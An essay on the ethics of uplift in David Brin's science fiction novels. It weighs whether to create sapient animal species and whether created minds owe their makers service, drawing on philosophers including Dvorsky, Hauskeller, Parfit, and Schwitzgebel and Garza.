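# David Brin's Uplift novels and the ethics of engineering dependent minds

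## The novels and their rules for patrons and clients

The Uplift novels are six science fiction novels by David Brin, an American writer trained as a physicist, published between 1980 and 1998. They describe an ancient interstellar civilization whose members turn promising animals into thinking beings through genetic engineering, selective breeding and education. Brin calls this uplift. The species that uplifts another is its patron, and the uplifted species is a client that owes its patron about 100,000 years of service. Humans come late to this civilization, having already uplifted chimpanzees and dolphins on their own. They treat these clients far better than custom requires, though not quite as equals.

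The arrangement raises moral questions that also apply outside the novels: whether anyone should make such minds, what the makers and the minds they make owe each other afterwards, and whether a maker may design a mind to serve. The answers to all three depend on details of the fictional law, such as how long the service lasts and who can punish a bad patron.

Brin's *Sundiver* (1980) is a detective story about an expedition into the Sun, where the crew find living things. In *Startide Rising* (1983), a starship crewed mostly by dolphins finds a fleet of ancient derelicts and has to escape the alien powers that want its secret. *The Uplift War* (1987) takes place at about the same time on Garth, a poor colony world of humans and chimpanzees. A birdlike species called the Gubru invades Garth to take hostages it can exchange for the same secret. A second trilogy followed: *Brightness Reef*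 (1995), *Infinity's Shore* (1996) and *Heaven's Reach* (1998). According to SF Encyclopedia's *Brin, David*, *Startide Rising* won both the Hugo and the Nebula, the field's best-known awards, and *The Uplift War* won a Hugo. *Contacting Aliens* (Brin and Lenagh, 2002), an illustrated guide written as a handbook for human field agents, adds dates and institutions but sometimes contradicts the novels.

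### Sapience, sentience and moral status

Sapience is the capacity for language, reasoning and planning at a human level. Sentience is the capacity for feelings such as pain or fear. A pig is sentient but not sapient. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, so that someone can wrong it. Many philosophers think sentience is enough for some moral status, and on that view a wild dolphin has it before uplift. Uplift adds sapience, which enables the animal to understand its own position and object to it.

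Brin's characters use the words more loosely. They talk of raising a species "to sentience" and of "pre-sentient" beasts when they plainly mean "to sapience" and "pre-sapient". A pre-sapient species is one that someone has judged capable of being raised. The habit has spread to the SF Dictionary, which defines *uplift* as making a "sentient" species from a non-sentient one and shows *Sundiver* as its earliest citation. Taken literally, that definition wouldn't describe the uplift of chimpanzees and dolphins, which can already feel.

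Writing about real animals in *Will we uplift other species to sapience?*, Brin (2014) describes "full sapience" as a set of abilities, including arguing, pondering, creating and handling tools, that would let other species join humans in managing the planet. This standard is demanding and partly social, since a sapient being in Brin's sense must be able to take part in group decisions and disagree with others.

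### From animal to patron

Galactic tradition credits the first uplift to the Progenitors, a vanished species who lived more than two billion years ago. According to Brin and Lenagh, the Progenitors had concluded that no central government could hold even two planets together, and that unrestrained competition for resources would ruin every galaxy. So they looked for a way to give each ambitious species a selfish reason to protect the future. Uplift serves this purpose well enough, because a species that wants clients needs living worlds for them to come from.

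The process starts with finding a candidate. The Institute of Migration decides which planets a species may settle and expects settlers to protect local life, especially anything with what the characters call Uplift Potential. The candidate need not be an animal. One character in *The Uplift War* supposes that the Kanten, a plantlike people, began as something like a network of forest vines before a species of gardeners uplifted them.

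The would-be patron then needs a licence. *Uplift Philosophy and Demography*, a careful fan reconstruction posted to a mailing list for Brin's readers, describes the process in detail, though it has no authority over the novels. In this version, the finder registers a claim with the Institute of Uplift, usually as a formality, and may sell it on. Permission to begin is much harder to get. The claimant must submit a plan and trial genetic work, and the Institute refuses most applications. A third species, the "uplift consort", represents the client's interests during the project.

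Patrons then alter their clients over many generations, and continue long after the clients can talk. Fiben Bolger, a chimpanzee pilot on Garth, carries a blue card from the Neo-Chimpanzee Uplift Board. The card gives him an open breeding clearance, second only to a white card, so he can join any group marriage and father children with little genetic counselling. A respectable family has invited him to marry in, and he can't tell whether they invited him because they like him or because of his card.

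The Galactic authorities examine the client in stages. Brin and Lenagh's timeline, counted back from the guide's present of 2492, has humans starting to uplift chimpanzees in 2103 and dolphins in 2126. Both became Stage 1 clients in 2227. Chimpanzees reached Stage 2 in 2241 and Stage 3 in 2490, while dolphins did not reach Stage 2 until 2331. The fan reconstruction has five stages. The patron brings the animal to sapience in the first and may still make drastic changes in the second. The third and fourth are for refinement, and the fifth, which always lasts 50,000 years, is for testing whether the result is stable. The whole sequence averages 100,000 years, so if Brin had anything similar in mind, humans have been moving recklessly fast.

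By tradition, clients owe their patrons allegiance and serve "for a thousand centuries or more", as Brin puts it in *The Uplift War*. Until its release, a client species may not found unsupervised colonies or take clients of its own. After release it may do both, and so can become a patron itself. Summaries sometimes shorten the term, to 10,000 years or, in Hoopla's blurb for *Startide Rising*, to "centuries", but *The Uplift War* and Brin's website agree on 100,000. The website also says, more bluntly than most of the characters do, that the patron "owns" the species for that time. A blurb for the 1987 omnibus edition, reproduced on BookWyrm (1987), gives the patrons' view, calling the term "modest payment for a priceless boon".

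At 25 years to a generation, an indenture of 100,000 years lasts 4,000 generations. With lifespans like ours, no client alive when the supposed debt arose would live to see the species released. Between the first generation and the last, clients would inherit the indenture from their parents, spend their whole lives under it, and pass it to their children.

The start of the indenture is also less clear than it looks. *Uplift Philosophy and Demography* warns that English-speaking characters use "indenture" for the period of alteration, for an apprenticeship that may follow it, and for the two together. In this version, the master controls the client's foreign policy during the apprenticeship and decides how its labour and earnings are used. A fan drew this distinction, but it matters morally. A species still being altered may need somebody in charge of it, much as a child does, but that reason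 no longer applies once the species has passed every test and is working to repay its maker.

### What a patron gains and what it can lose

The most obvious benefit patrons get from clients is labour. An older species, the Gooksyu, uplifted the Gubru, who now have clients of their own, the four-footed Kwackoo. In *The Uplift War*, Kwackoo preen an official's feathers, open a ceremonial door and serve drinks to candidates for high office. The official is fond of them and thinks of them as "loyal creatures, to be allowed some minor impertinences", much as a considerate master might think of a footman.

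Having clients also gives a species status. At a farewell ceremony on Garth, a departing ambassador bows slightly less deeply to the human leader than to another envoy, because humans rank low among patrons. Fiben, a chimpanzee in the honour guard, concludes that his own species ranks lower still. Status also brings material benefits. A human character explains that the Institutes had to allow humans colonies because they were patrons with two client species, though the Institutes mostly gave them worlds that others had wrecked.

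Patrons and clients also form clans that fight and negotiate together, and this can matter more than the clients' labour. Near the end of *The Uplift War*, the Thennanin, a military power until then hostile to Earth, adopt gorillas whom humans had secretly begun to uplift. The adoption makes the Thennanin reluctant allies of Earth, and according to Brin and Lenagh, this alliance keeps Earth safe for the moment.

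A patron can lose all this. The standard example, which human schoolchildren learn "several times", is the Nahalli. They had uplifted the Bururalli, a species of quarrelsome carnivores, and vouched for them as responsible citizens. The newly released Bururalli settled on Garth and killed nearly every large animal there. The major clans sent fleets and exterminated the Bururalli. The Nahalli became clients again as punishment for their negligence and, according to the guide, were indentured to the Thennanin "for rehabilitation". Clienthood, the normal childhood of an uplifted species, can therefore also be a punishment, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is a gift.

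The law looks weaker where the victim is the client. Even on Garth, where a whole planet was dying, the inspectors took about a century to arrive. The timeline in *Contacting Aliens* records that an abused client species, the Karrank, won release and received a planet to recover on. But the entry is dated 400 million years ago, and according to the guide, anything older than 300 million years may be myth. Brin also reports hints that a patron called the Nighthunters raised its clients as worthy prey and promised them freedom on the day they conquered their makers. The clients apparently succeeded, and the story doesn't mention an Institute.

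### Why humans are an anomaly

Galactic doctrine does not allow for a species that reached the stars by itself. Most humans in the novels believe that they are such a species, known in slang as "wolflings". Many Galactics consider this heresy and prefer to believe that a patron began work on our ancestors and then abandoned them. Brin leaves the question open in *Sundiver*. If the Galactics are right, humans are an unfinished client species, and either their patron wronged them badly, or they still have obligations to it, or both.

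Wolflings are rare, though the sources disagree on how rare. In *The Uplift War*, humans are the first in more than fifty million years, but Brin and Lenagh place the previous case, a species called the Paranaj, only 12 million years ago. The Paranaj were extinct within a few hundred years of their discovery. The gentler prospect for a newly found wolfling was adoption, in which an older species took it as a client with or without its consent.

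Humans escaped indenture through a coincidence. The first aliens one of their ships met, in 2212, were the Tymbrimi, who liked them. Earth had also just granted citizenship to its uplifted chimpanzees and was about to do the same for dolphins. (The guide's narrative gives the uplift work two centuries before contact, but its timeline allows 109 years for the chimpanzees and 86 for the dolphins.) The Tymbrimi argued that a species with two clients was already a patron, and after 15 years of politics they won. No wolfling had ever risen so far so suddenly. The reasoning seems to be that only a species past its own indenture may take clients, so having clients proved adulthood, even for a species that had never served anyone.

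The victory is not secure, because several hostile clans are still trying to show that humans are unfit and want humans, chimpanzees and dolphins all put up for adoption. A matriarch of the Soro, one of Earth's most powerful enemies, recommends "a trustworthy guide" and says it would be for the Earthlings' own good, which is much the same as what humans have said about chimpanzees.

### What Brin was answering

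Brin named H. G. Wells, Pierre Boulle, Mary Shelley and Cordwainer Smith as predecessors when asked what first drew him to the subject. In Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), a surgeon reshapes animals into tormented imitations of people. The apes in Boulle's *Planet of the Apes* (1963) began as servants and later became rulers. Smith, an American writer of the 1950s and 1960s, invented "underpeople", who were made from animals to do humanity's work and for a long time had no rights. Brin complained that such writers always assumed the makers would spoil things by enslaving what they had made. He thought these warnings were wholesome but the theme was overworked. He wanted to ask what would happen if people did this with the morals of a modern liberal society, tolerant to a fault and eager for variety.

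Shelley's novel doesn't quite fit the complaint, because Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature rather than enslaving it. The creature's grievance is that its maker gave it life and nothing else. The closest parallel in Brin's universe is the Galactic theory about human beings.

Brin kept the older assumption but gave it to the aliens. *Dolphins and Chimps and Aliens, Oh My* (2017), an essay on *Startide Rising*, describes the contrast he evidently intended, in which humans try to treat their clients as equals while some Galactics treat theirs as little more than slaves. Brin has high hopes for the human side, and in *David Brin's worlds of Uplift* he describes the clients as "wise partners" who would add other kinds of mind to our civilization. He also mentions artificial intelligence as another way people imagine getting such partners.

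But Brin's liberal society is never free to act entirely as it chooses. In Brin and Lenagh's account, Earth's uplift committees follow Galactic rules strictly because any lapse would give hostile clans an excuse to act against them. Some of the remaining inequality between humans and their chimpanzee and dolphin clients may therefore be necessary to keep all three species from falling under worse rulers. Some of it is surely also convenient for the humans, who decide which inequalities are necessary.

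## Whether it is right to raise an animal species to sapience

By the time the novels begin, humans have already made sapient chimpanzees and dolphins, and the characters can only argue about how to treat them. Brin expects real people to face the earlier choice, whether to make such beings at all, and thinks they should go ahead. His case, put together from interviews and essays, runs roughly as follows:

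1. Sapience is good for those who have it.
2. Few species reach it without help.
3. Anyone who can give others a great good at a bearable cost should do so.
4. The animals would accept if they could understand the offer.

If all four premises are true, humans should uplift some species once they know how. The fourth premise is meant to answer the objection that the animals were not asked.

### The glass ceiling

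The second premise is the easiest to defend. In 2014 Brin listed animals in which researchers had found simple language or tool use, among them grey parrots, ravens, sea lions, elephants and prairie dogs. These animals come from very different lineages but seem to have stopped at about the same level, which Brin calls a glass ceiling. In *Toward sapience*, Brin (2021) added the biologist Ernst Mayr's point that in four billion years Earth has produced billions of species but only one sapient one, which nearly died out several times.

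Tony Fisk, a reader of that post, replied that he would find this more convincing if somebody could identify what was holding the other species back. Another reader suggested energy, since the human brain uses about a fifth of the calories we eat. Part of the clustering may also come from the tests, because researchers tend to look for early forms of things humans do well. But the premise doesn't depend on finding a mechanism, because it requires only that dolphins are unlikely to develop philosophy by themselves any time soon, which Brin's critics don't dispute.

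The glass ceiling doesn't show that animals are missing out, though the phrase suggests that they are trying to get through. In VICE's *If We Can Make Animals Smarter, Should We?*, Daniel Povinelli, a biologist who has studied animal intelligence for decades, similarly objects to the word "uplift" because he thinks it implies a hierarchy with humans at the top. *There is a Riddle Here* (Aalders, 2017) finds the same hierarchy assumed in uplift fiction, even in stories meant to question it.

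### Whether sapience is good for an animal

George Dvorsky, a Canadian bioethicist, has made the most ambitious argument that animals need uplift. *All Together Now*, his 2008 paper, starts from a question posed by the American philosopher John Rawls: what rules would people choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, talents or psychology? Rawls thought they would guard against the worst case and choose rules that favoured the least advantaged. Dvorsky adds that they shouldn't know their species either. He thinks someone who might turn out to be an ape or a dolphin would want uplift to be available. He concludes that uplift technology would be what Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever else they want, and that humans would be unjust to keep it to themselves.

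The conclusion depends on what the choosers believe about animal lives. Dvorsky's worst case is being born a great ape, elephant or dolphin "in the midst of an advanced human civilization". That civilization causes much of what is bad about the position, so a chooser who feared it might ask for clean oceans and an end to captivity. These changes would help animals already alive and wouldn't require new biology. Povinelli similarly says that people could release captive chimpanzees or end factory farming now.

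Michael Hauskeller, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, rejects the comparison that Dvorsky's argument relies on. In *Do Animals Have a Bad Life?* (2018), he argues that even if some things are objectively good, what is good for an animal depends on its kind. A dolphin that never reads a novel isn't missing anything a dolphin needs. If that is right, its life isn't worse than ours merely because it is a dolphin's life, and there is no duty to rescue the dolphin from it. But this doesn't show that a sapient dolphin would have a bad life, so someone could accept Hauskeller's argument and still think uplift permissible.

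It is also not obvious that sapience makes a life happier. Povinelli pointed out that humans suffer in some ways because of their higher-order thinking. He added that many of the transhumanists he had met, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, were very unhappy. Dvorsky, a transhumanist himself, called such objections unproven and unimaginative. They are unproven, but so is the first premise, and whoever proposes to alter another species should probably have to prove their case.

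The economist Miles Kimball gives a different reason for uplift. In *The Moral Duty of Uplift (in David Brin's Sense)*, a 2020 post on his blog, Supply Side Liberal, he proposes changing a species as little as safety allows, until its members can write novels. The novels would help humans understand minds unlike their own, and Kimball thinks that loving those who are different is the highest form of love. He concedes that humans may not be ready, because they still find it hard to love other humans who are different. Most of the benefits he describes go to humans. Brin also describes a benefit to humans in io9's *Should we upgrade the intelligence of animals?* (2012), where he says that we would be lonely if we turned away "without trying".

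### Brin's replies to his critics

Some critics say that uplift would destroy what is valuable in the animals. Hauskeller writes in the 2017 paper *Animals in Transhumanism* that the whole approach aims at "the destruction of the animal as an animal". Brin replies that any project would alter only a small, selected population, which would soon become a new species, while the original stock lived on in restored habitats. If people kept to that plan, there would still be wild dolphins, and the objection would be much weaker.

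But the reply creates a problem for Brin's own argument. If humans can leave nearly all dolphins as they are without wronging them, then dolphins have no claim to uplift, and it's hard to see who is owed the duty in the third premise. Dvorsky avoids this problem by going much further. He told VICE that humans would eventually "just uplift the planet", which is consistent with his view of justice but leaves no original stock to preserve. An advocate can't comfortably promise to preserve wild dolphins while insisting that justice requires uplifting them.

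Brin's second reply is to the charge of arrogance. He asks why lending a hand to others shouldn't be called "human generosity". The motive may well be generous, but people can usually refuse a gift, and the giver doesn't usually decide what sort of person will receive it. Kimball would breed uplifted species to be nonviolent, at least towards humans, much as our ancestors turned wolves into dogs. That may be prudent, but humans would be setting this condition for their own safety.

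In *Le transhumanisme et les animaux* (2018), the French translation of the 2017 paper, Hauskeller finds the same attitude in a scene from *Sundiver*. Jeffrey, an uplifted chimpanzee, loses his temper and attacks a human. Jacob, the human hero, tells him that he is behaving like an animal, and Jeffrey recoils as if slapped. When he apologizes, Jacob praises him for acting like a real man. A human who attacked a colleague might get the same rebuke, so the scene is weaker evidence than Hauskeller suggests. But Jeffrey is insulted by comparison to his own ancestors and complimented by comparison to someone else's. Dvorsky denies that uplift means making animals human, but in a reply quoted in Futurismic's *Uplift ethics, round two*, he lists speech and complex language among the important improvements.

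The third reply is Brin's view that if Western science forbids uplift experiments, someone will do them in secret, and that only open work under relentless criticism has a good chance of limiting the pain. *Startide Rising* supports this view. Ignacio Metz, a human uplift specialist, has placed dolphins with experimental gene grafts among the starship's crew. As the danger grows, several of the ordinary dolphins panic and fall back into an animal state of mind. Some of the experimental ones behave worse, joining a mutiny, and K'tha-Jon, a huge petty officer with killer whale genes, hunts a shipmate through the sea. Open debate beforehand might have kept K'tha-Jon off the ship.

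The Bururalli, who stripped Garth of its large animals, are a harder case for Brin. Their patrons had uplifted them under the Galactic system of licences and examinations, yet they reverted to a pre-sapient state after their release. Public supervision failed because nobody detected the fault in time.

Real laboratories might miss changes in an animal's cognition too. Steve Goldman, a neuroscientist at the University of Rochester, put human glial cells, which support neurons, into the brains of baby mice and found that the mice learned faster. H. Isaac Chen, who grafts human brain tissue into rats at the University of Pennsylvania, told VICE that researchers don't routinely test such animals for cognitive changes, because the tests take time and usually have little to do with the main research question. Openness doesn't help much if researchers haven't done those tests. Velcro City's *Uplift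 ethics and transhuman hubris* reports a more cautious rule proposed by the philosopher Thomas Baldwin, that scientists should hold off if modified monkeys begin to acquire abilities like those of chimpanzees.

### The generations in between

Brin finds most compelling the objection that the generations between the first experiments and the finished species would suffer, even with great care. He told Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?* that the early and intermediate stages would involve mistakes "and a lot of pain". He expects the benefits to come after a few hundred years. Three hundred years would mean about twelve generations of chimpanzees who were not at home among wild chimpanzees and could not yet live as equals among humans.

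Some of the suffering is easy to predict. One of Brin's readers argued that people should lengthen a dog's life before making it intelligent, because a dog that could think like a person would know it had only about twelve years to live. Other animals would suffer from their surroundings. Francesca Ferrando, a philosopher at New York University, told VICE that she objects less to altering a rat's brain than to giving a much more intelligent rat the life of an ordinary laboratory rat.

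Brin borrows from Jonas Salk, who developed the first successful polio vaccine and said that our task is to be good ancestors. Brin writes that every generation exists to suffer what it must for its grandchildren. He says dolphin parents already make sacrifices for their young, and if they could see what their descendants might become, "I think they would volunteer."

This is admirable advice for people deciding what to do with their own lives, but it works less well as a reason for imposing suffering on someone else. Parents who go hungry for their children have chosen to, or at least acted on their own attachment, whereas the in-between chimpanzees would suffer because humans had selected them for it. Some of the expected gains aren't for the animals' grandchildren, either. Brin hopes that dolphins will help humans manage the oceans and that the descendants of elephants will live in asteroid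 colonies.

Supporters of uplift face another difficulty when they compare apes to disabled people. Dvorsky says we can think of great apes as "disabled humans", and James Hughes, director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, has compared uplifting animals to helping disabled citizens. The comparison is supposed to show that apes have a claim on our help. But Hughes also told io9 that nobody should tolerate invasive and lethal research on disabled people without their consent, on the promise that it might someday benefit others like them. If apes have the standing the comparison gives them, they should have the same protection, and it's hard to see how anyone could develop uplift without violating it. Hughes answers that the research might eventually enable apes to argue their own case. This seems to be only a small point in its favor, and Hughes himself thinks it only "slightly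 improves the ethical calculus".

### Asking a dolphin

The fourth premise relies on hypothetical consent, the consent that someone would give if they could. Doctors use something similar when they treat an unconscious patient, judging what the patient would want from the patient's known values. A dolphin has preferences too, but none about philosophy or starships. To imagine it weighing Brin's offer, we have to imagine that it can already reason about the distant future, which means imagining a dolphin that has already been uplifted.

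Dvorsky offers two ways around this. The first is to ask what the choosers behind Rawls's veil would accept, which brings back the earlier doubts about what they believe. The second, "uplift sampling", is to uplift a few individuals and let them speak for their species. This would at least produce evidence, and if the first speakers were miserable, that would be a strong reason to stop. If they were content, it would show that sapient chimpanzees can enjoy being sapient, but not that ordinary chimpanzees had been missing anything. The first speakers would also have had no say in their own uplift.

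### The non-identity problem

Uplift in Brin's sense works mainly through breeding and genetic changes over many generations, but both sides have so far talked as if it happens to an individual, who then gains or suffers by it. That is true of a brain implant in an adult monkey. In that case, Dvorsky reasonably answers worries about identity by saying that an animal that keeps its memories may look back on its old life as an adult looks back on childhood.

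Suppose such a programme eventually produces a talking chimpanzee called Ada. Without it, her ancestors would have mated with different partners at different times, and she would never have existed. So the programme didn't make Ada better or worse off than she would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The British philosopher Derek Parfit made it famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), with the example of a girl of fourteen who decides to have a child. If she waited, she could give a child a better start in life, but it would be a different child. Provided that her actual child has a life worth living, it's hard to say that she harmed him by having him. (Editing one existing embryo is less clear, since it might have grown into the same individual with an ordinary mind. The problem returns with its descendants.)

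This weakens the case for a duty to uplift. Brin's image of a helping hand implies that someone already exists to be helped, but the chimpanzees alive today would get nothing from the programme, and some of them would have to carry the altered embryos. If nobody creates Ada, she will never exist to have a complaint. Rawls's choosers don't support the duty either, because they choose rules for beings who will exist anyway, while uplift determines who will exist. Brin's dolphins would be volunteering others for most of the suffering. Advocates can still say that the world would be better with Ada in it. That may be a good reason to create her, but people don't usually think they wrong the children they decide not to have.

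The critics' case also has a problem. Brin jokes that uplifted teenagers will protest that they didn't ask to be this smart, but one could answer that there was never going to be a less smart version of them. Hauskeller's complaint that uplift denies animals the freedom to live as the kind of creature they are has the same problem, since Ada was never going to be an ordinary chimpanzee. Even the in-between generations can't easily claim that the programme harmed them, unless their lives are worse than never existing.

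That argument must be incomplete, or Metz could excuse almost anything he did to K'tha-Jon by pointing out that K'tha-Jon wouldn't exist without the graft. Parfit suggested comparing outcomes without having to identify a victim. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. Extended to dolphins, this principle gives a reason to reject a hasty programme when a careful one could produce as many dolphins with better lives, even though they would be different dolphins. The principle doesn't settle whether to start, because Brin's plan adds a new population to the old one, so the total number would depend on that choice.

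The non-identity problem also doesn't excuse harm to anyone who would have existed anyway. The large animals of Garth would have existed without the uplift of the Bururalli, K'tha-Jon's shipmates without Metz's graft, and the chimpanzees in the first experiments without uplift. Their complaints are the strongest against uplift, and a programme that couldn't answer them shouldn't begin. If it could, and if the new animals were likely to have good lives, creating them might be permissible, but I can't find a duty to do so in any of these arguments.

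## Whether a created mind owes its maker service

Even if nobody has a duty to create a client species, a patron might still create one, and do it well enough that the clients are glad to be alive. The Galactics believe that such clients are in debt. Their argument, which the omnibus blurb on BookWyrm summarises briefly, has four steps. The patron gave the client an enormous benefit. Anyone who receives an enormous benefit owes the giver for it. The giver may collect the debt as labour. If the first clients die before working off the debt, their descendants must continue to work it off.

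The first step, that uplift benefits the clients, is doubtful because these particular clients would never have existed without it. Even if sapience does benefit them, it's unclear how much they owe. The blurb calls the gift priceless. If that is literally true, no amount of labour can match its value, and a term of 100,000 years is as arbitrary as a term of 100. It would be more sensible to base the debt on what the patron put in. By Brin and Lenagh's dates, humans took chimpanzees from the start of uplift to Stage 3 in 387 years. A patron that worked at that pace and required a year of service for each year of work would have to release its clients after a few centuries. Most patrons take far longer, but during that time they also have the use of their clients and the status that clients bring.

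### Gifts and debts

If a stranger paints your house while you are on holiday and leaves a bill, you don't owe the money, even if you love the colour, because you never had a chance to refuse. A patron could answer that people sometimes do have to pay for help they didn't ask for. A hospital can usually charge a patient who arrived unconscious, and a wild chimpanzee is no more able to agree to uplift than that patient was to agree to surgery. This comparison is more favourable to the patron, but the hospital rescued the patient from something. It also can charge only a reasonable fee, and it can't make a patient who is unable to pay work as the surgeon's servant.

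Someone who has received a great kindness usually owes gratitude, but the Galactic argument treats that gratitude as a debt. A debtor owes a set amount and nothing more once it is paid, and the creditor can sell the debt or sue for it. Nobody can sell a claim to another person's gratitude, and thanks given under threat mean little. Gratitude also depends on the giver's motives, so a client has much less reason to be grateful to a patron that wanted servants than to one that wanted it to flourish.

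Galactic custom doesn't tie a client's service to what its patron gave it. In the fan reconstruction of the law, whoever discovers a promising species can sell the claim to it. The clans that want humans put up for adoption would make clients of a species that can already think. They would no doubt alter humans further and call that a benefit, but they couldn't claim to have given them sapience. In practice, the rule seems to be that junior species serve senior ones, and the debt is a justification added afterwards.

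Even a real debt doesn't normally entitle the creditor to years of the debtor's life. The word "indenture" recalls the contracts that poor Europeans signed to get to colonial America, typically promising four to seven years of work in return for passage. Those contracts were often cruel, but the servants had at least signed them and could hope to live to see them end.

### Four thousand generations

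No individual client will outlive a Galactic indenture, which lasts 4,000 generations. A species that entered service when the Sumerians began to write, about 5,000 years or 200 generations ago, would still have 3,800 generations left to serve.

Creditors can usually claim what a dead debtor leaves behind, but they can't make the debtor's children work off the rest. A Galactic might reply that clients don't inherit their debt, because each is born with the sapience that the patron designed and so owes for it personally. But the first child born after the species' release has the same sapience and owes nothing. If the gift puts every recipient in debt, the service should never end, and if it doesn't, most of the 4,000 generations serve for no reason.

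The debt might instead belong to the species as a whole, but it would differ from a national debt. Citizens pay interest on money borrowed before they were born, but their government did borrow it and may have spent it on roads they still use. A client species never borrowed anything. Citizens also meet their debt through taxes and can often vote or emigrate, while members of a client species must give up their freedom.

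Readers of the novels were arguing in the 1990s about whether clients owe their patrons service. On the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, Anders Sandberg called Brin's indenture "an important moral point" and observed that several of the alien patrons were far from ideal. Sandberg had the patrons demand that clients "serve us for a measly 10,000 years", a tenth of the term in the novels. Brent Allsop (1997), in *Re: On uplifting*, disagreed, at least half jokingly. He wrote that it would be very immoral for a species to uplift him and then refuse to let him repay it, because he would be left with endless guilt and feelings of inadequacy. He also asked how much longer than 10,000 years he would need to repay, with interest, all the ancestors who had made his existence possible.

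Allsop is right that it can be humiliating to receive a great deal and have no way of giving anything back, and a decent patron would accept a client's help. But this is a reason to let clients give something back, and the Galactics force them to. Allsop can also volunteer only himself, not his great-grandchildren, who might feel less guilty than he does.

The question about ancestors makes the debt look even stranger. At 1 per cent interest a year, a debt left unpaid for 10,000 years grows by a factor of about 10<sup>43</sup>, so nobody could ever pay it, and nearly all of Allsop's creditors are dead anyway. People who feel they owe something to their ancestors usually try to do well by their own children instead. The Galactic system allows this, since a client may become a patron, but only after it has completed its service to its own patron and been released.

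### What makers owe

A cleverer defence of indenture does not rely on gratitude. Patrons uplift clients because they expect service, and without that service there would be no uplift and no clients. A client whose life is good on the whole therefore has nothing to complain about, because it could not have had any other life.

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) examine this reasoning in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They imagine a robot with a human range of thought and feeling that cost $1,000 to build and costs $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot objects to being killed for a magazine, and the owner calls it an ingrate that should be thankful for the time it has had. The owner could point to a steer that lives happily on good pasture and exists only because a rancher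 plans to eat it. Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure what to think about the steer, but they compare the robot to the son of a couple named Ana and Vijay. He is happy until he is nine, when his parents decide they would prefer a boat. Nobody else will take him, so they kill him painlessly. They wouldn't have had him if they had known they must support him until he was eighteen, but that doesn't excuse killing him. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that a child's existence is "not a callable debt".

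The example can be changed to answer a patron who accepts all this but still claims the labour because indenture is milder than killing. Suppose Ana and Vijay let their son live but take everything he earns until he dies, then do the same to his children. They had him for this purpose and would otherwise have stayed childless. He may still be glad to be alive, but his parents can't bind him by a condition they agreed between themselves before he existed. Uplift in the novels also doesn't depend on the promise of indenture, since humans had uplifted two species before they heard of the custom.

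Schwitzgebel and Garza think most of the obligation falls on the maker. Someone who deliberately makes a being that can suffer must either support it or send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. A maker who also chooses the being's characteristics must avoid ones that condemn it to pointless misery. They think an employer's obligations are usually too weak a model for the maker's. A parent's are closer, and a god's may be the best model when the maker has profound control over the creature and its surroundings. They add that a whole society can share the responsibility if it accepts policies that harm the beings it has made.

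The argument is about artificial intelligence, but it rests on the maker's creation and control of a mind, so it also applies to patrons. A patron decides which clients will breed and what their grandchildren will be like. If clients are prone to panic or can't bear solitude, the patron may have made them that way or chosen not to change it. The patron is therefore much more responsible for its clients' traits than ordinary parents are for their children's.

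Many people believe that grown children should look after their parents in old age, and a client might have a similar duty to a patron that had brought it up well. But such a duty comes more from years of care than from having been made, so a parent who disappeared at the birth can't claim much. It also doesn't pass to the four-thousandth generation. A client may owe a good patron loyalty and some help in trouble, but that is far less than indenture.

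### How humans treat their clients

The human characters mostly agree. According to EBSCO's *The Uplift Sequence by David Brin*, Galactics despise them for treating clients as partners. The starship in *Startide Rising* carries 150 dolphins, seven humans and one chimpanzee, and is the first that humans have put under dolphin command. On Garth, Fiben went to university with the son of the human leader and draws half pay as a reserve officer. He thinks humans should have uplifted something else if they wanted clients who didn't scratch. Well-educated chimpanzees there "talk grunt" to tease humans, and the better humans take the teasing with good humor.

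Humans are the senior partners in their relationship with uplifted chimpanzees. In the opening chapters of Brin's *The Uplift War*, a human governs the planet and humans command the militia, while a chimpanzee on a tractor tends the lawn at Government House. Humans also control which chimpanzees may have children. Fiben, a chimpanzee, has a blue card, and the family that wants to marry him hold green cards, a lower but still respectable grade. Probationers rank lowest and have only limited rights to breed.

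The official reason for controlling reproduction is that uplift isn't finished, and it is a serious reason. Nobody has yet settled the best genetic mix for dolphins, and the mutiny in *Startide Rising* shows what a bad mix can do. If harmful traits spread through a small population, later generations will suffer. But few decisions are more personal than whether to have a child, and a card that records a chimpanzee's genetic value soon becomes a mark of social rank. Fiben is lucky to have a blue card. The Gubru recruit some of their collaborators from the resentful chimpanzees at the bottom, including a probationer called Irongrip.

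### Guardians and masters

Humans could call themselves guardians who hold authority over their clients for the clients' own good, and only until the clients can manage without it. The Soro matriarch says much the same about humans, so the word alone doesn't justify the authority. It helps to ask who benefits from the authority, who decides when it ends, and whether the client can appeal or leave.

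A guardian may not live off the ward. Kwackoo who serve drinks to Gubru officials aren't learning to be independent, and the Gubru plainly get the benefit. Humans do better, but they also benefit, because they owe their standing as patrons, and therefore their colonies, to having clients. Fiben flies an ancient scoutship against an invasion fleet partly because humans are too big for the cockpit.

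A client's service ends after a fixed term of 100,000 years, which isn't based on what clients can do. Children also come of age on a fixed date, but lawmakers chose that date because most people are ready by then. SF Encyclopedia notes that the relationship between patron and client softens over millennia, but a patron can soften its rule without giving it up. Humans can't just release the chimpanzees, because hostile clans would try to adopt them, but humans could let them run more of the planet Garth. The Gubru use poison gas to take most of Garth's humans hostage and expect the chimpanzees to be helpless without their patrons. Instead, the chimpanzees help run a resistance, and Gailet Jones, a graduate student, leads one branch of it. This is strong evidence that chimpanzees can manage most things other than their own genetics, though it doesn't prove that they should manage those yet.

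A chimpanzee can complain to humans and even mock them, which a Kwackoo probably can't do to a Gubru. But a chimpanzee that wants to leave has nowhere to go, since the rest of the galaxy is worse.

### Culla and the gorillas

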